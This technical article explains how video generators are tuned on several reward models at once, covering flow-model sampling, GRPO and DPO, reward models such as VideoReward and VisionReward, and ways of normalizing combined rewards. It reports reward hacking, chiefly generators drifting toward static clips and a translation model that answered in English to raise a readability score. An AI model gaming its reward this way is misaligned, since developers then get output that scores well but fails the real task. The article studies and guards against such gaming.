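# Balancing several rewards and limiting over-optimization when tuning video generators on preferences

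## How video generators are tuned on rewards, and why one reward is not enough

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces a short clip from a text prompt, sometimes combined with a starting image. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned videos, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model toward videos that people prefer. One common method is to score the generator's videos automatically with a reward model and train the generator to produce videos that score higher. Some reward models predict human judgments, while others use a measurement such as optical flow (the estimated displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next).

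People want a video to have a sharp picture, natural movement, content that matches the prompt, and objects that keep their shape and identity throughout. Tuning hard on one of these tends to damage the others. The most visible symptom is a video with almost no movement.

### From noise to video

Most current video generators work on a compressed form of the video rather than directly on pixels. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, describes the usual pipeline. An encoder compresses the video in space and time into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. A transformer network, with the text prompt fed into its layers, generates a new latent, and a decoder turns it into frames.

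The network generates by removing noise gradually. To train it, developers take the latent x₀ of a real video and an array of random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise). As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from the video to the noise with velocity ε − x₀. The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt and predicts this velocity, and training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and ε − x₀. Models of this type are called flow models. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead, but on this straight path either prediction can be converted into the other.

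To generate a video, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0. At each step, the network predicts a velocity and the sampler moves a small distance against it. For example, suppose the latent is a single number, with a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8. A step of 0.1 toward the data gives 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, which is the mixture at t = 0.4.

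When generating a video, the network has no access to x₀. Many different videos could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*). Early steps therefore point toward a blend of plausible videos, and a particular clip emerges only over many steps (often around 50). A deterministic sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same clip. Samplers can also add a little fresh noise along the way, so that one starting point leads to several different clips, and some of the tuning methods below depend on this.

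Nearly all generators also use classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for images. During training they dropped the condition (for a video generator, the prompt) at random, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. At sampling time the two predictions combine. In velocity form:

v = v(no prompt) + s·[v(prompt) − v(no prompt)]

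At s = 1 the prompt has its ordinary influence, and larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changes. If the predictions without and with the prompt are 0.5 and 0.8, a guidance scale of 5 gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.0. Ho and Salimans varied the guidance strength on ImageNet pictures and found a trade-off between the quality of individual samples and the diversity of the set. *Generative Models* (2026) likewise reports that stronger guidance makes samples match the prompt more closely but reduces their diversity. CFG is not a form of tuning, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. But it does change the videos that a reward model scores, so a comparison of two models at different guidance scales is hard to interpret.

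### The objective behind reward tuning

Pretraining teaches a model what videos are like, which is a different matter from what people want. Li and colleagues note that pretrained generators tend to reproduce the "average" web video, often with motion blur, static scenes or careless composition. Their survey sorts the remedies into supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, self-training and distillation, tuning on preferences and rewards, and steering at generation time. Most methods for tuning on preferences and rewards share one objective:

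maximize E[r(x, c)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The prompt is c, the video is x, and the reward is r. The distribution of the tuned model's videos is p, and that of the reference model's videos is p_ref. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the tuned model's videos, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

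This problem has an exact solution. Liu and colleagues build their tuning methods on it, while Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, give it only as background, before proposing a method that applies the reward directly to the training of the velocity. The solution is:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c)·exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Collecting the terms of the objective into a single logarithm gives β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The optimum is p* because the first term does not depend on p and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when p equals p*.

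The effect of a reward model's mistake depends strongly on β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes a lively clip 90% of the time and an almost still clip 10% of the time, and that the reward model mistakenly scores the still clip 0.5 higher because its frames are cleaner. The optimal share of still clips is then about 15% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.25, and 94% at β = 0.1.

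Adding a constant to every reward in the formula changes nothing, because Z cancels it out, so only reward differences between videos for the same prompt matter. A video to which the reference model assigns zero probability stays impossible at any β, because tuning only reweights videos the generator can already produce. Actual training stops well short of the optimum. Flow models also do not directly provide the probability of a finished video, as Choi and colleagues stress, so every practical method uses some approximation. The percentages above therefore show the direction in which tuning pushes the generator, but they are not forecasts for a real run.

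### Learning from groups and from pairs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that came to video from language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of clips, and a reward model scores them. In the notation of Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, the advantage of clip i is its score relative to the group:

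Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four clips with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes clips with positive advantages more likely and clips with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and an optional KL term holds the model near the reference. The clips in a group differ because the sampler injected different noise. According to a derivation in the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), which documents an open video generator, the update in effect alters the velocity so that future samples drift the way the helpful noise pushed them.

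Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a faint but steady bias in a reward model into full-sized updates. If three clips score 0.50 and a fourth, slightly stiller clip scores 0.52, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73. The best clip in the previous example had a smaller advantage, even though the scores there were far apart.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs instead. A person, or a reward model standing in for one, marks the better of two clips for the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the preferred clip relative to the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline for both. Solving the formula for the optimum above for the reward gives r = β·log(p*/p_ref) + β·log Z. Since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one clip's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO can therefore compute the difference in reward from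 the generator's and reference model's probabilities, without running a separate reward model during training. For flow models, Liu and colleagues replace the missing probabilities with errors in the predicted velocity. DPO offers no protection against biased preferences, so if the labels favor the clip with less motion often enough, the generator learns to produce less motion.

### Four dimensions and a benchmark

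Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators to compare pairs of videos separately on three dimensions, and much of the later work uses the same three. Visual quality (VQ) covers what a viewer could judge without movement, such as clarity, detail and aesthetic appeal. Motion quality (MQ) is whether the movement is stable, physically reasonable, natural and easy to make out. Text alignment (TA) is whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt. Consistency, which is whether textures, backgrounds and identities hold over time, is best treated as a fourth dimension. Its typical failures are flicker, warping and faces that gradually change into someone else's.

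These dimensions are less separate than their names suggest. In the annotation guidelines of Liu and colleagues, motion quality includes both stability between frames and clearly visible movement. A single score therefore covers two properties that conflict, since the easiest way to make a video stable is to reduce its movement.

Most researchers measure results with *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite that splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with roughly 100 prompts and its own automatic measure. Seven dimensions cover the video itself, including the consistency of subject and background, flicker, smoothness of motion and the quality of single frames. The other nine cover how well the video matches the prompt. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, still reports all 16 dimensions along with a total score.

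Dynamic degree is the most important dimension here. Huang and colleagues estimate the optical flow between consecutive frames and average the largest 5% of the flow values, so that a small moving object still counts. They classify a video as static if this average falls below a threshold. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that are not static. If 60 of 100 test clips exceed the threshold, the score is 0.60, regardless of how far they exceed it. The score also depends heavily on the prompts. VideoCrafter, an early generator, scored 89.72% on prompts with moving subjects and 51.63% on prompts about background scenes, so a comparison before and after tuning needs to use the same prompts.

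Huang and colleagues added the dynamic degree dimension because some models produced static videos even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. A clip that repeats a single frame gets essentially perfect scores on four of those measures. Subject and background consistency average the similarity of each frame's features to those of the first and the preceding frame, which is 1 for identical frames. The flicker score is (255 − d)/255, where d is the mean pixel difference between consecutive frames, so it is also 1 when d = 0. For smoothness, the benchmark drops every other frame and checks how well an interpolation model can restore it, which is trivial when nothing has changed. The clip fails only on dynamic degree, and a total that averages over many dimensions may hide this trade-off.

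### How a single reward goes wrong

Over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising a reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own reward model, which can still give a high score to a video that people can see has become markedly worse. This happens because the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. The two usually rise together early in tuning, but later the easiest remaining ways to raise the reward may be ones that don't improve quality.

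For scores that judge a video frame by frame, those gains come from reducing motion. Movement brings blur, half-formed hands and passing distortions, which lower the scores of the frames they appear in. Take a moving clip whose four frames score 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.71, for an average of 0.72. A clip that holds the first frame throughout averages 0.80. Li and colleagues observe that pretrained models already lean toward static scenes and very small movements, because limited motion leaves less room for visible errors. Still clips therefore have a substantial share of the reference probability, which is then multiplied by exp(r/β).

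The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* shows example videos that become more static when the generator is tuned on an image-quality score averaged over all frames. Its developers added a motion reward to counteract this. Choi and colleagues also find that preference and visual-quality rewards can favor nearly static videos. *SHIFT* (2026) addresses a loss of dynamic degree, a measure of motion, in image-to-video generators, using rewards based on optical flow and the tracks of individual points.

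Consistency rewards have the same weakness. *WorldAlign* (2026) used a reward for keeping the static parts of a scene geometrically consistent. This reduced geometric errors but also suppressed motion, even though the reward calculation left out moving subjects. Adding a reward for camera movement raised the dynamic degree from 0.42 to 0.70.

A generator can raise a raw motion score without making objects move more, because optical flow registers any apparent displacement, whatever its cause. A shaking camera produces flow across the whole frame, and a rippling wall or flickering texture can produce it too. *WorldAlign* compared ways of finding the moving regions in generated videos and found that both optical flow and scene flow (the three-dimensional equivalent) also marked distorted static regions as dynamic. This was a test of detection rather than a training run, so it does not establish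 how quickly a generator would learn to exploit the error. However, a reward for the amount of flow would treat some defects as movement. The dynamic degree has the same weakness, since it also relies on optical flow.

Combining rewards helps to the extent that their errors differ. A motion score penalizes a frozen clip, and a frame-quality score penalizes a rippling wall. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* credits such mutual constraints with limiting over-optimization on any single score. Two rewards that both score isolated frames would not provide this check, because the same still clip can score well on both.

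Tuning should therefore improve every dimension that matters without reducing motion or stability. A rise in consistency is progress only if the dynamic degree has not fallen on the same prompts. If the dynamic degree rises, the added movement must not be shake, flicker or warping.

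## Choosing what to score and which models score it

Reward tuning conveys people's preferences to the generator only through scores, so a defect that no reward model measures does not lower the score. Developers therefore need to know what each reward model measures and how often it agrees with people.

Most recent video reward models start from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images or video along with text and normally answers in text. Developers then train it further to grade videos.

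### Learning scores from comparisons

VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues released as VideoAlign, is a fairly small model of this kind, with about two billion parameters. To train it, they ran 16,000 prompts through 12 video generators to produce 108,000 videos. They then paired videos that different generators had made from the same prompt, which gave them 182,000 annotated examples. For each pair, annotators picked the better video or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

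The annotators also graded every video from 1 to 5, which allowed a comparison of two training methods. One version of the model learned to predict the grades. Another learned from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two videos, and training adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible. On pairs with a clear winner, learning from comparisons reached 73.5% accuracy for motion quality, against 65.6% for learning from grades. The gain for text alignment was under one percentage point. Liu and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that annotators can often tell two clips apart even when they give both the same grade, which, judging by these numbers, matters most for motion.

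The formula has no outcome for a tie, and the resulting model often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators considered equal. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a version with three outcomes:

P(A better) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

P(B better) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ·exp(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

The constant θ, set to 5, controls the predicted chance of a tie. With equal scores, the chance of a tie is 67%, and each video has a 17% chance of winning. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance that people prefer it is about 60%, and the chance of a tie is still 38%. A win for A is the most likely outcome only when A leads by more than about 1.5 points.

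With ties counted, this change raised accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion quality. Accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell by about one percentage point. The benefit may be smaller than this when tuning with GRPO, because equally good clips now get nearly equal scores, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge the remaining differences.

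Liu and colleagues also had to keep the prompt from influencing scores that should not depend on it. Many scorers read the video and the prompt, then compute all their scores from the last position in the sequence, so the same video can get a different visual-quality score with a different prompt. VideoReward instead has a special token for each dimension, and each token can draw only on what precedes it. The VQ and MQ tokens come before the prompt, and the TA token comes after it. Separate tokens raised motion accuracy on clear pairs from 72.4% to 74.7%, but visual accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.7%.

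This arrangement keeps the prompt from affecting VQ and MQ, but the two scores can still influence each other, since the same network computes both from the same video. Because MQ doesn't depend on the prompt, only the text alignment score can reflect the mismatch when the prompt describes a sprint and the clip shows a stroll. MQ may also be too low for a clip that is rightly almost still, such as one generated from a prompt describing a calm lake.

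### How often VideoReward agrees with people

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on 26,500 new pairs, made from the output of 12 generators on 420 prompts. The table shows its accuracy and that of random scores, in percent.

| Dimension | Random, ties included | VideoReward, ties included | VideoReward, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4 | 59.7 | 75.7 |
| Motion quality | 59.1 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
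| Text alignment | 37.3 | 53.8 | 72.2 |

When ties count, the test treats any score difference below a threshold as a predicted tie and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. A scorer with no information can therefore do well by calling nearly everything a tie. Random scores are 59% accurate on motion, which suggests that annotators saw no difference in motion quality in about that share of pairs. VideoReward has the highest motion accuracy, 66%, but this is only 7 points above random, compared with 12 for visual quality and almost 17 for text alignment. Even where annotators had a clear preference, its motion score ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

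Accuracy could be even lower during tuning. Each training pair came from two different generators, but the clips in a GRPO group all come from one generator and may differ less.

Scorers also transfer poorly between generations of video models. VideoScore, an earlier reward model, ranked 71.7% of clear pairs correctly on a benchmark made up mostly of older, two-second clips, but only 50.2% on the newer test set, which is no better than chance. On the older clips, Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score, because picture and motion differed too much from its training data. Before using any published scorer, a developer should check it against human judgments of clips from the generator to be tuned.

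The amount of movement is only one of VideoReward's six criteria for motion quality. The other five (stability, naturalness, smoothness, clean edges around moving objects, and clarity of motion) are easier to satisfy when little moves. The model's prompt includes an instruction to give largely static videos a low motion score. However, the model learned its scores from annotators' choices, so the actual penalty for stillness depends on how annotators weighed a clip with little movement against a livelier one with flaws. The accuracy figures do not separate out these comparisons.

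### Adding up answers to yes/no questions

A single motion score does not show whether a clip lost points for jerky movement or for hardly moving. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the judgment into 64 yes/no questions about each video, grouped into nine dimensions. Stability has 12 questions, Dynamic has 8, and Physics has 4. Annotators answered the questions for 33,000 videos, 3,000 of them real, and Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to reproduce the answers.

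The final reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Each x is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Xu and colleagues obtained the weights by logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of videos for which people had stated an overall preference. The regression uses the differences between two videos' answers to find the weights that best predict the preferred one. Because the sum is simple, a developer can trace any score back to particular answers, or add up only the answers to the questions in one dimension.

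A weighted sum can also rise while motion falls. Suppose a clip gets 0.5 if the subject matches the prompt, 0.3 if the picture is stable and 0.1 if the subject moves. A still clip that meets the first two criteria scores 0.8, while a moving clip that matches the prompt but wobbles slightly scores 0.6.

Something similar happened when Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to choose preference pairs for tuning CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator. When they chose pairs by total score, the total rose from 4.303 to 4.515, but the Dynamic score, which measures movement, fell by more than a third, from 0.053 to 0.034. Dynamic supplied only about 1% of the total, so the total barely penalized the loss of movement, and a gain of 0.088 in content preservation outweighed it. A stricter rule for choosing pairs, discussed later with preference data, made the drop in Dynamic smaller but didn't eliminate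 it.

VisionReward agreed with people in 72.1% of cases, excluding ties, on 1,000 pairs of videos from the same three open generators that supplied the pairs for learning its weights. On the newer videos in Liu and colleagues' test set, it ranked 67.6% of clear pairs correctly by overall quality, against 73.6% for VideoReward. Each team reported the best result for its own model on its own test set, so the results may somewhat overstate how good both models are.

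### Reasoning before giving a score

The answers to 64 questions locate a fault without describing it. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write an analysis of a video before grading it from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment, and physical and common-sense consistency. The data cover 27,168 videos from more than 20 generators.

Annotators gave each video three grades and short comments, such as a note that the brightness is unstable. A large language model then expanded the comments into full explanations and proposed its own grades without seeing the human ones. When the two grades differed by at most one point, He and colleagues kept the human grade. They averaged grades that differed by two points, and had the language model grade the video again when the difference was three or more. In a check of 14,853 grades, the language model matched the human exactly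 in 32% of cases and differed by two points in 14%, so some of the training grades are averages of a human grade and a model grade.

VideoScore2 first learned to imitate the explanations and grades. He and colleagues then used GRPO to train the scorer itself further. An answer received a reward of 1.0 if all three grades matched the labels, a smaller reward if some were off by one point, and nothing if any grade was off by two or more. Performance on their own test set peaked around 300 training steps and then declined.

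On 500 held-out videos, VideoScore2 matched the human grade exactly 50.1% of the time for visual quality, 43.9% for text alignment and 39.1% for physical consistency. Around 90% of its grades were within one point of the human grade. For physical consistency, its exact-match rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier scorer's, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it still struggles with physics and common sense.

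In a comparison made after the imitation stage, training with written explanations improved the prediction of absolute grades but reduced accuracy on both tests of pairwise preference. On VideoReward's test set, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 50.8%. This is a drawback for GRPO and DPO, which both depend on ranking clips for the same prompt. In He and colleagues' own evaluation, VideoReward also beat the finished VideoScore2 on the same test set, by 59.7% to 51.5%, although VideoScore2 had the higher average over four outside tests.

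How the model turns these grades into decimals also matters when they are used as rewards. The published formula multiplies the most likely grade by its probability. Taken literally, it turns a grade of 4 with probability 0.70 into 2.80 and a grade of 3 with probability 0.95 into 2.85, so the clip with the lower grade ranks higher.

The most important limitation for balanced tuning is that none of the three scores directly measures the amount of movement. The original VideoScore had a dimension for this, but He and colleagues dropped it because the right amount depends mostly on the prompt. They also moved temporal consistency into visual quality. Dropping the movement dimension makes sense for evaluation, since a portrait needs less movement than a car chase. But tuning a generator on these three scores alone would do little to preserve movement, except where a missing action lowered text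 alignment.

### Scoring frames, and scoring motion without color

Image scorers are an alternative for judging visual quality, and they work surprisingly well on very short clips. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the image scorer PickScore was slightly more accurate than VisionReward on clips of about two seconds. Image scorers fall behind on longer clips, where more of what people care about happens between frames. On six-second clips, the best one reached 62.5% accuracy, almost 10 points below VisionReward.

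The developers of LongCat-Video accepted this limitation and used other scorers for motion. For picture quality they chose HPSv3, an image scorer that rates both a picture's quality and how well it fits a given text. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, they derived two separate rewards from it.

The first pairs every frame with the same generic prompt, "A high-quality image", and averages the scores over the clip. Since the prompt is always the same, score differences between clips reflect picture quality.

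The second reward scores each frame against the video's caption and uses only the top 30% of the scores. A caption often describes events that no single frame can show. If a dog runs into an empty kitchen in a ten-frame clip, the seven frames without the dog might score 4 and the three with it 9. The average over all frames is 5.5, while a clip with the dog standing in the kitchen from the start would average 9. Using only the best three frames gives both clips a 9, which removes the penalty for letting the scene change.

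Removing that penalty does not reward movement. Both clips in the example score the same, and the generic-prompt reward still favors cleaner frames. Neither reward depends on the order of events, so shuffling the frames would leave both scores unchanged. This is consistent with the drift toward static video that the developers observed when they tuned on HPSv3 alone.

Motion therefore needed a scorer that processes the clip as a video. LongCat-Video uses a model based on VideoAlign, trained further on the team's own annotations. This scorer turned out to favor particular colors, which would let the generator raise its motion score during tuning by changing the palette without improving movement. The team therefore converted the videos to grayscale, both when training the scorer and when using it. The text-alignment scorer, also based on VideoAlign, still receives color because a prompt may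 specify a color, such as a red car.

The report's evidence is that validation loss (the error on videos held out from training) started to rise later with grayscale than with color. This suggests less overfitting, but it does not directly measure how well the scorer judges motion. Grayscale also hides some color changes. For example, a jacket that drifts from red to green at constant brightness looks stable. VideoReward's criteria for stability include fluctuating colors, so without color the motion score misses part of what it was meant to cover.

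### Scoring identity without rewarding copied faces

Consistency between frames is especially important when a generator has to show particular people. In *Identity-GRPO*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on generators that take photographs of several people and a prompt describing what they do together. The usual automatic check runs each frame through ArcFace, a face-recognition network, and measures how similar the faces are to those in the reference photographs.

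That similarity also depends on things other than identity. If the photograph shows a woman facing the camera, a clip in which she keeps facing the camera might average 0.85, and one in which she turns to her partner might average 0.65. A generator tuned on this score could raise it by pasting the reference face into every frame with its original pose and expression, which Meng and colleagues call the "copy-and-paste" effect. This closely resembles the frozen clip, because natural head movement lowers the reward.

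Their alternative is a reward model trained on comparisons, with the same three-outcome formula as VideoReward. Several steps in preparing the data help to separate identity from pose and action:

- They used an image editor to produce new views of each person for the reference images, so that a matching pose would no longer be a reliable sign of a matching person.
- In some training pairs the better video is the real one from which the references came. The scorer therefore learns from examples in which people who move naturally beat a generated imitation.
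- They discarded pairs in which one video matched the prompt much better than the other, since that difference could have decided the preference.

This produced 10,000 automatically labeled pairs and 5,000 labeled by people. Meng and colleagues first trained a preliminary scorer on the human labels, then kept only the automatic labels that agreed with it, about 48%. The filtering was necessary because adding all the automatic labels to the human ones reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.2%, while adding only the filtered ones raised it to 87.7%. Shifting gradually from automatic to human labels during training raised it to 89.0%. ArcFace reached 77.2% on the same benchmark of 500 human-annotated samples.

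Tuning two generators with this reward raised the average identity score from 2.61 to 3.10 for VACE-1.3B and from 3.81 to 4.06 for Phantom-1.3B. These scores come from the same model that supplied the reward, so the user study is better evidence. Participants judged identity more consistent in the tuned model's videos in 76% of comparisons for VACE and 63% for Phantom.

Meng and colleagues also found that using the same starting noise for every clip in a group kept the reward from rising. The reference photographs already fix most of a person's appearance, so clips that share starting noise hardly differ in identity. With different starting noise, the clips differed enough for GRPO to compare them.

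The separation of identity from movement remains only partly tested. The annotation guidelines also mentioned visual quality and agreement with the prompt, so the score doesn't measure identity alone. More importantly, the evaluation didn't compare motion before and after tuning, so it can't show whether people in the tuned videos move as much as before.

### Putting a set of scorers together

The scorers differ most in how they treat the amount of movement.

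| Scorer | What it scores | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Visual quality, motion quality, text alignment | One of six criteria for motion quality |
| VisionReward | Nine dimensions and a weighted total | A separate dimension, but a tiny part of the total |
| VideoScore2 | Visual quality, text alignment, physical consistency | Deliberately left out |
| HPSv3 in LongCat-Video | Quality of frames, match with the caption | Not measured |
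| Identity-GRPO's reward model | Identity of the people shown | Not measured |

Overlap between rewards is easy to miss because the same name can cover different things. VideoReward counts stability over time as part of motion quality, while VideoScore2 counts it as part of visual quality. A developer who took visual quality from VideoScore2 and motion quality from VideoReward would reward stability twice and the amount of movement at most once, which favors still clips. LongCat-Video's rewards also overlap, since both the caption-based HPSv3 reward and the text-alignment scorer measure agreement with the text. Some overlap is harmless if the weights account for it. A developer can check by scoring a few hundred clips from the generator with every candidate and seeing which scores rise and fall together, and which fall as movement increases.

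Using one model to score every dimension takes fewer resources, and all the scores come from the same annotators and data. But an unusual texture or color may cause errors in the shared network that raise several scores at once. LongCat-Video's scorers receive different inputs (single frames, grayscale video and color video), so their errors are more likely to differ. None of these studies compares one scorer with several in otherwise identical tuning runs, so the only support for using several is this reasoning and LongCat-Video's examples. With either approach, developers should record each dimension's score separately during tuning, because the VisionReward results show that a total score can reveal little about motion.

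None of these scorers measures the amount of movement as a physical quantity, so some developers add a reward based on optical flow. Scorers can also miss brief flicker. VideoReward, VideoScore2 and Identity-GRPO's reward model all sample two frames per second, which is every twelfth frame of a clip at 24 frames per second, so they miss a one-frame flash 11 times out of 12. HPSv3 scores every frame in its generic-prompt reward, but a sudden jump between two clean frames does not affect the score.

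VideoReward and VideoScore2 were trained on clips of at most six seconds, so their scores are untested on slow changes over a minute, such as one face gradually turning into another. Every scorer here also rates one video at a time, so no score will fall if tuning makes a generator produce nearly the same clip each time it receives a given prompt.

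## Putting rewards on one scale and adding them

Using several reward models gives each clip several scores, but GRPO needs a single advantage per clip. A developer can multiply each score by a weight and add the results, but the scores may have no common unit. *Geo-Align* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tuned a generator that re-renders an existing video along a new camera path, using five rewards: the errors in the camera's rotation and position, VideoAlign's scores for visual and motion quality, and HPSv3's rating of single frames. Adding an angle, a distance and three learned scores without rescaling them would make their balance depend on arbitrary units.

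### Why a weight does not set a reward's influence

Suppose a generator makes four clips for one prompt, and the rewards for picture quality and motion each have a weight of 1. The table shows the raw scores and the z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is above or below the group's mean.

| Clip | Picture | Motion | Raw sum | Picture z-score | Motion z-score | Sum of z-scores |
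|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (liveliest) | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D (still) | 11 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |

Clip D has the highest raw sum even though nothing in it moves. Picture scores differ by up to 3 points and motion scores by only 0.9, so motion cannot make up the difference. Only these differences matter here because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

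GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the sums, 0.78, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Picture quality alone would give the same values, so the motion reward has no effect on this group.

With z-scores, the two rewards have the same spread, so at equal weights they cancel out and the group produces no update. Unequal weights determine which clips are favored. With weights of 1 for picture quality and 1.5 for motion, clip A gets an advantage of 0.67 and clip D gets −0.67. To balance the raw scores instead, motion would need a weight of about 3.3, the ratio of the standard deviations (1.118 and 0.335). At that weight, all four clips have a total of 11.

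The rewards cancel completely only because they rank the clips in exactly opposite orders. If clips B and C swapped motion scores, the summed z-scores would be 0, −0.89, 0.89 and 0. Clip C, which has a good picture and a fair amount of movement, would win. The raw sum would still favor the motionless clip, by 11.0 to 10.6.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a general formula for the correlation between one reward and the advantage that GRPO computes from the raw sum:

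corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ·σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the sum, and Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances of reward i with the other rewards. A covariance is the correlation of two rewards multiplied by both standard deviations. If picture quality and motion had the standard deviations in the table but were uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage would be 0.96 and 0.29. With the actual scores, the covariance of −0.375 outweighs motion's own variance of 0.1125, and motion's correlation with the advantage is −1. Training would therefore favor videos with lower motion scores, even though motion has a positive weight.

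Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to answer in English, which the Japanese readability scorer rated very easy to read. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model judge preferred the tuned model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. When they normalized each reward separately, accuracy rose slightly to 0.66, readability reached 0.69, and the judge preferred the tuned model in 68.8% of comparisons.

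This loophole existed with or without separate normalization. In a parallel experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the outputs after ordinary GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with separate normalization. Once the readability reward included a large penalty for using the wrong language, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's ratings of the two methods were close. Fixing a faulty reward can therefore matter more than changing how it is combined with the others.

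### Summing first or normalizing first

The two orders of calculation are:

- **Sum, then normalize:** A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), where R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ
- **Normalize, then sum:** A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

All means and standard deviations come from the clips for one prompt. MO-GRPO uses the second formula with equal weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does too, then normalizes the resulting advantages over the whole batch of prompts. This last step keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards.

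The argument for GDPO starts with the information lost when rewards are summed before they are normalized. Suppose a language model writes two answers, and two rewards each score them 0 or 1. The first answer gets 0 on both rewards. Summing first gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer gets 1 on one reward or on both (using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1). Normalizing each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer gets 1 on both, so succeeding on both rewards counts for more than succeeding on one.

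Video scores are usually continuous, so identical values are less common. In *BalCapRL*, a paper on image-captioning models, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores. They point out that if the rewards are summed first, any two outputs with the same total get the same advantage, however the total is divided among the rewards.

Normalizing each reward first can also erase differences between outputs. Within a group, it amounts to a raw sum with weights of wₖ/σₖ, and outputs with equal rescaled sums still get equal advantages. All four clips in the table, for example, get an advantage of zero. Normalization changes the trade-off between rewards, meaning how much picture quality a clip can give up for a given gain in motion.

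Normalizing the rewards first also makes the weights easier to adjust. If motion has a raw weight of 3.2 in the example, the totals are nearly tied at 10.88, 10.92, 10.96 and 11.00. But GRPO divides these small differences by their own standard deviation, so the still clip again gets an advantage of 1.34. At a weight of 3.4, the order reverses and the liveliest clip gets 1.34. A developer trying out raw weights would see little change and then a sudden switch. With rewards normalized first, the balance corresponding to a raw weight of 3.2 gives the still clip an advantage of only 0.05. GDPO's batch step could enlarge this again, but only if most groups in the batch were equally close to balance.

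Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on language models for tool calling, mathematics and programming. In tool calling, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Omitting the standard deviation from GRPO lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and no answers had the correct format.

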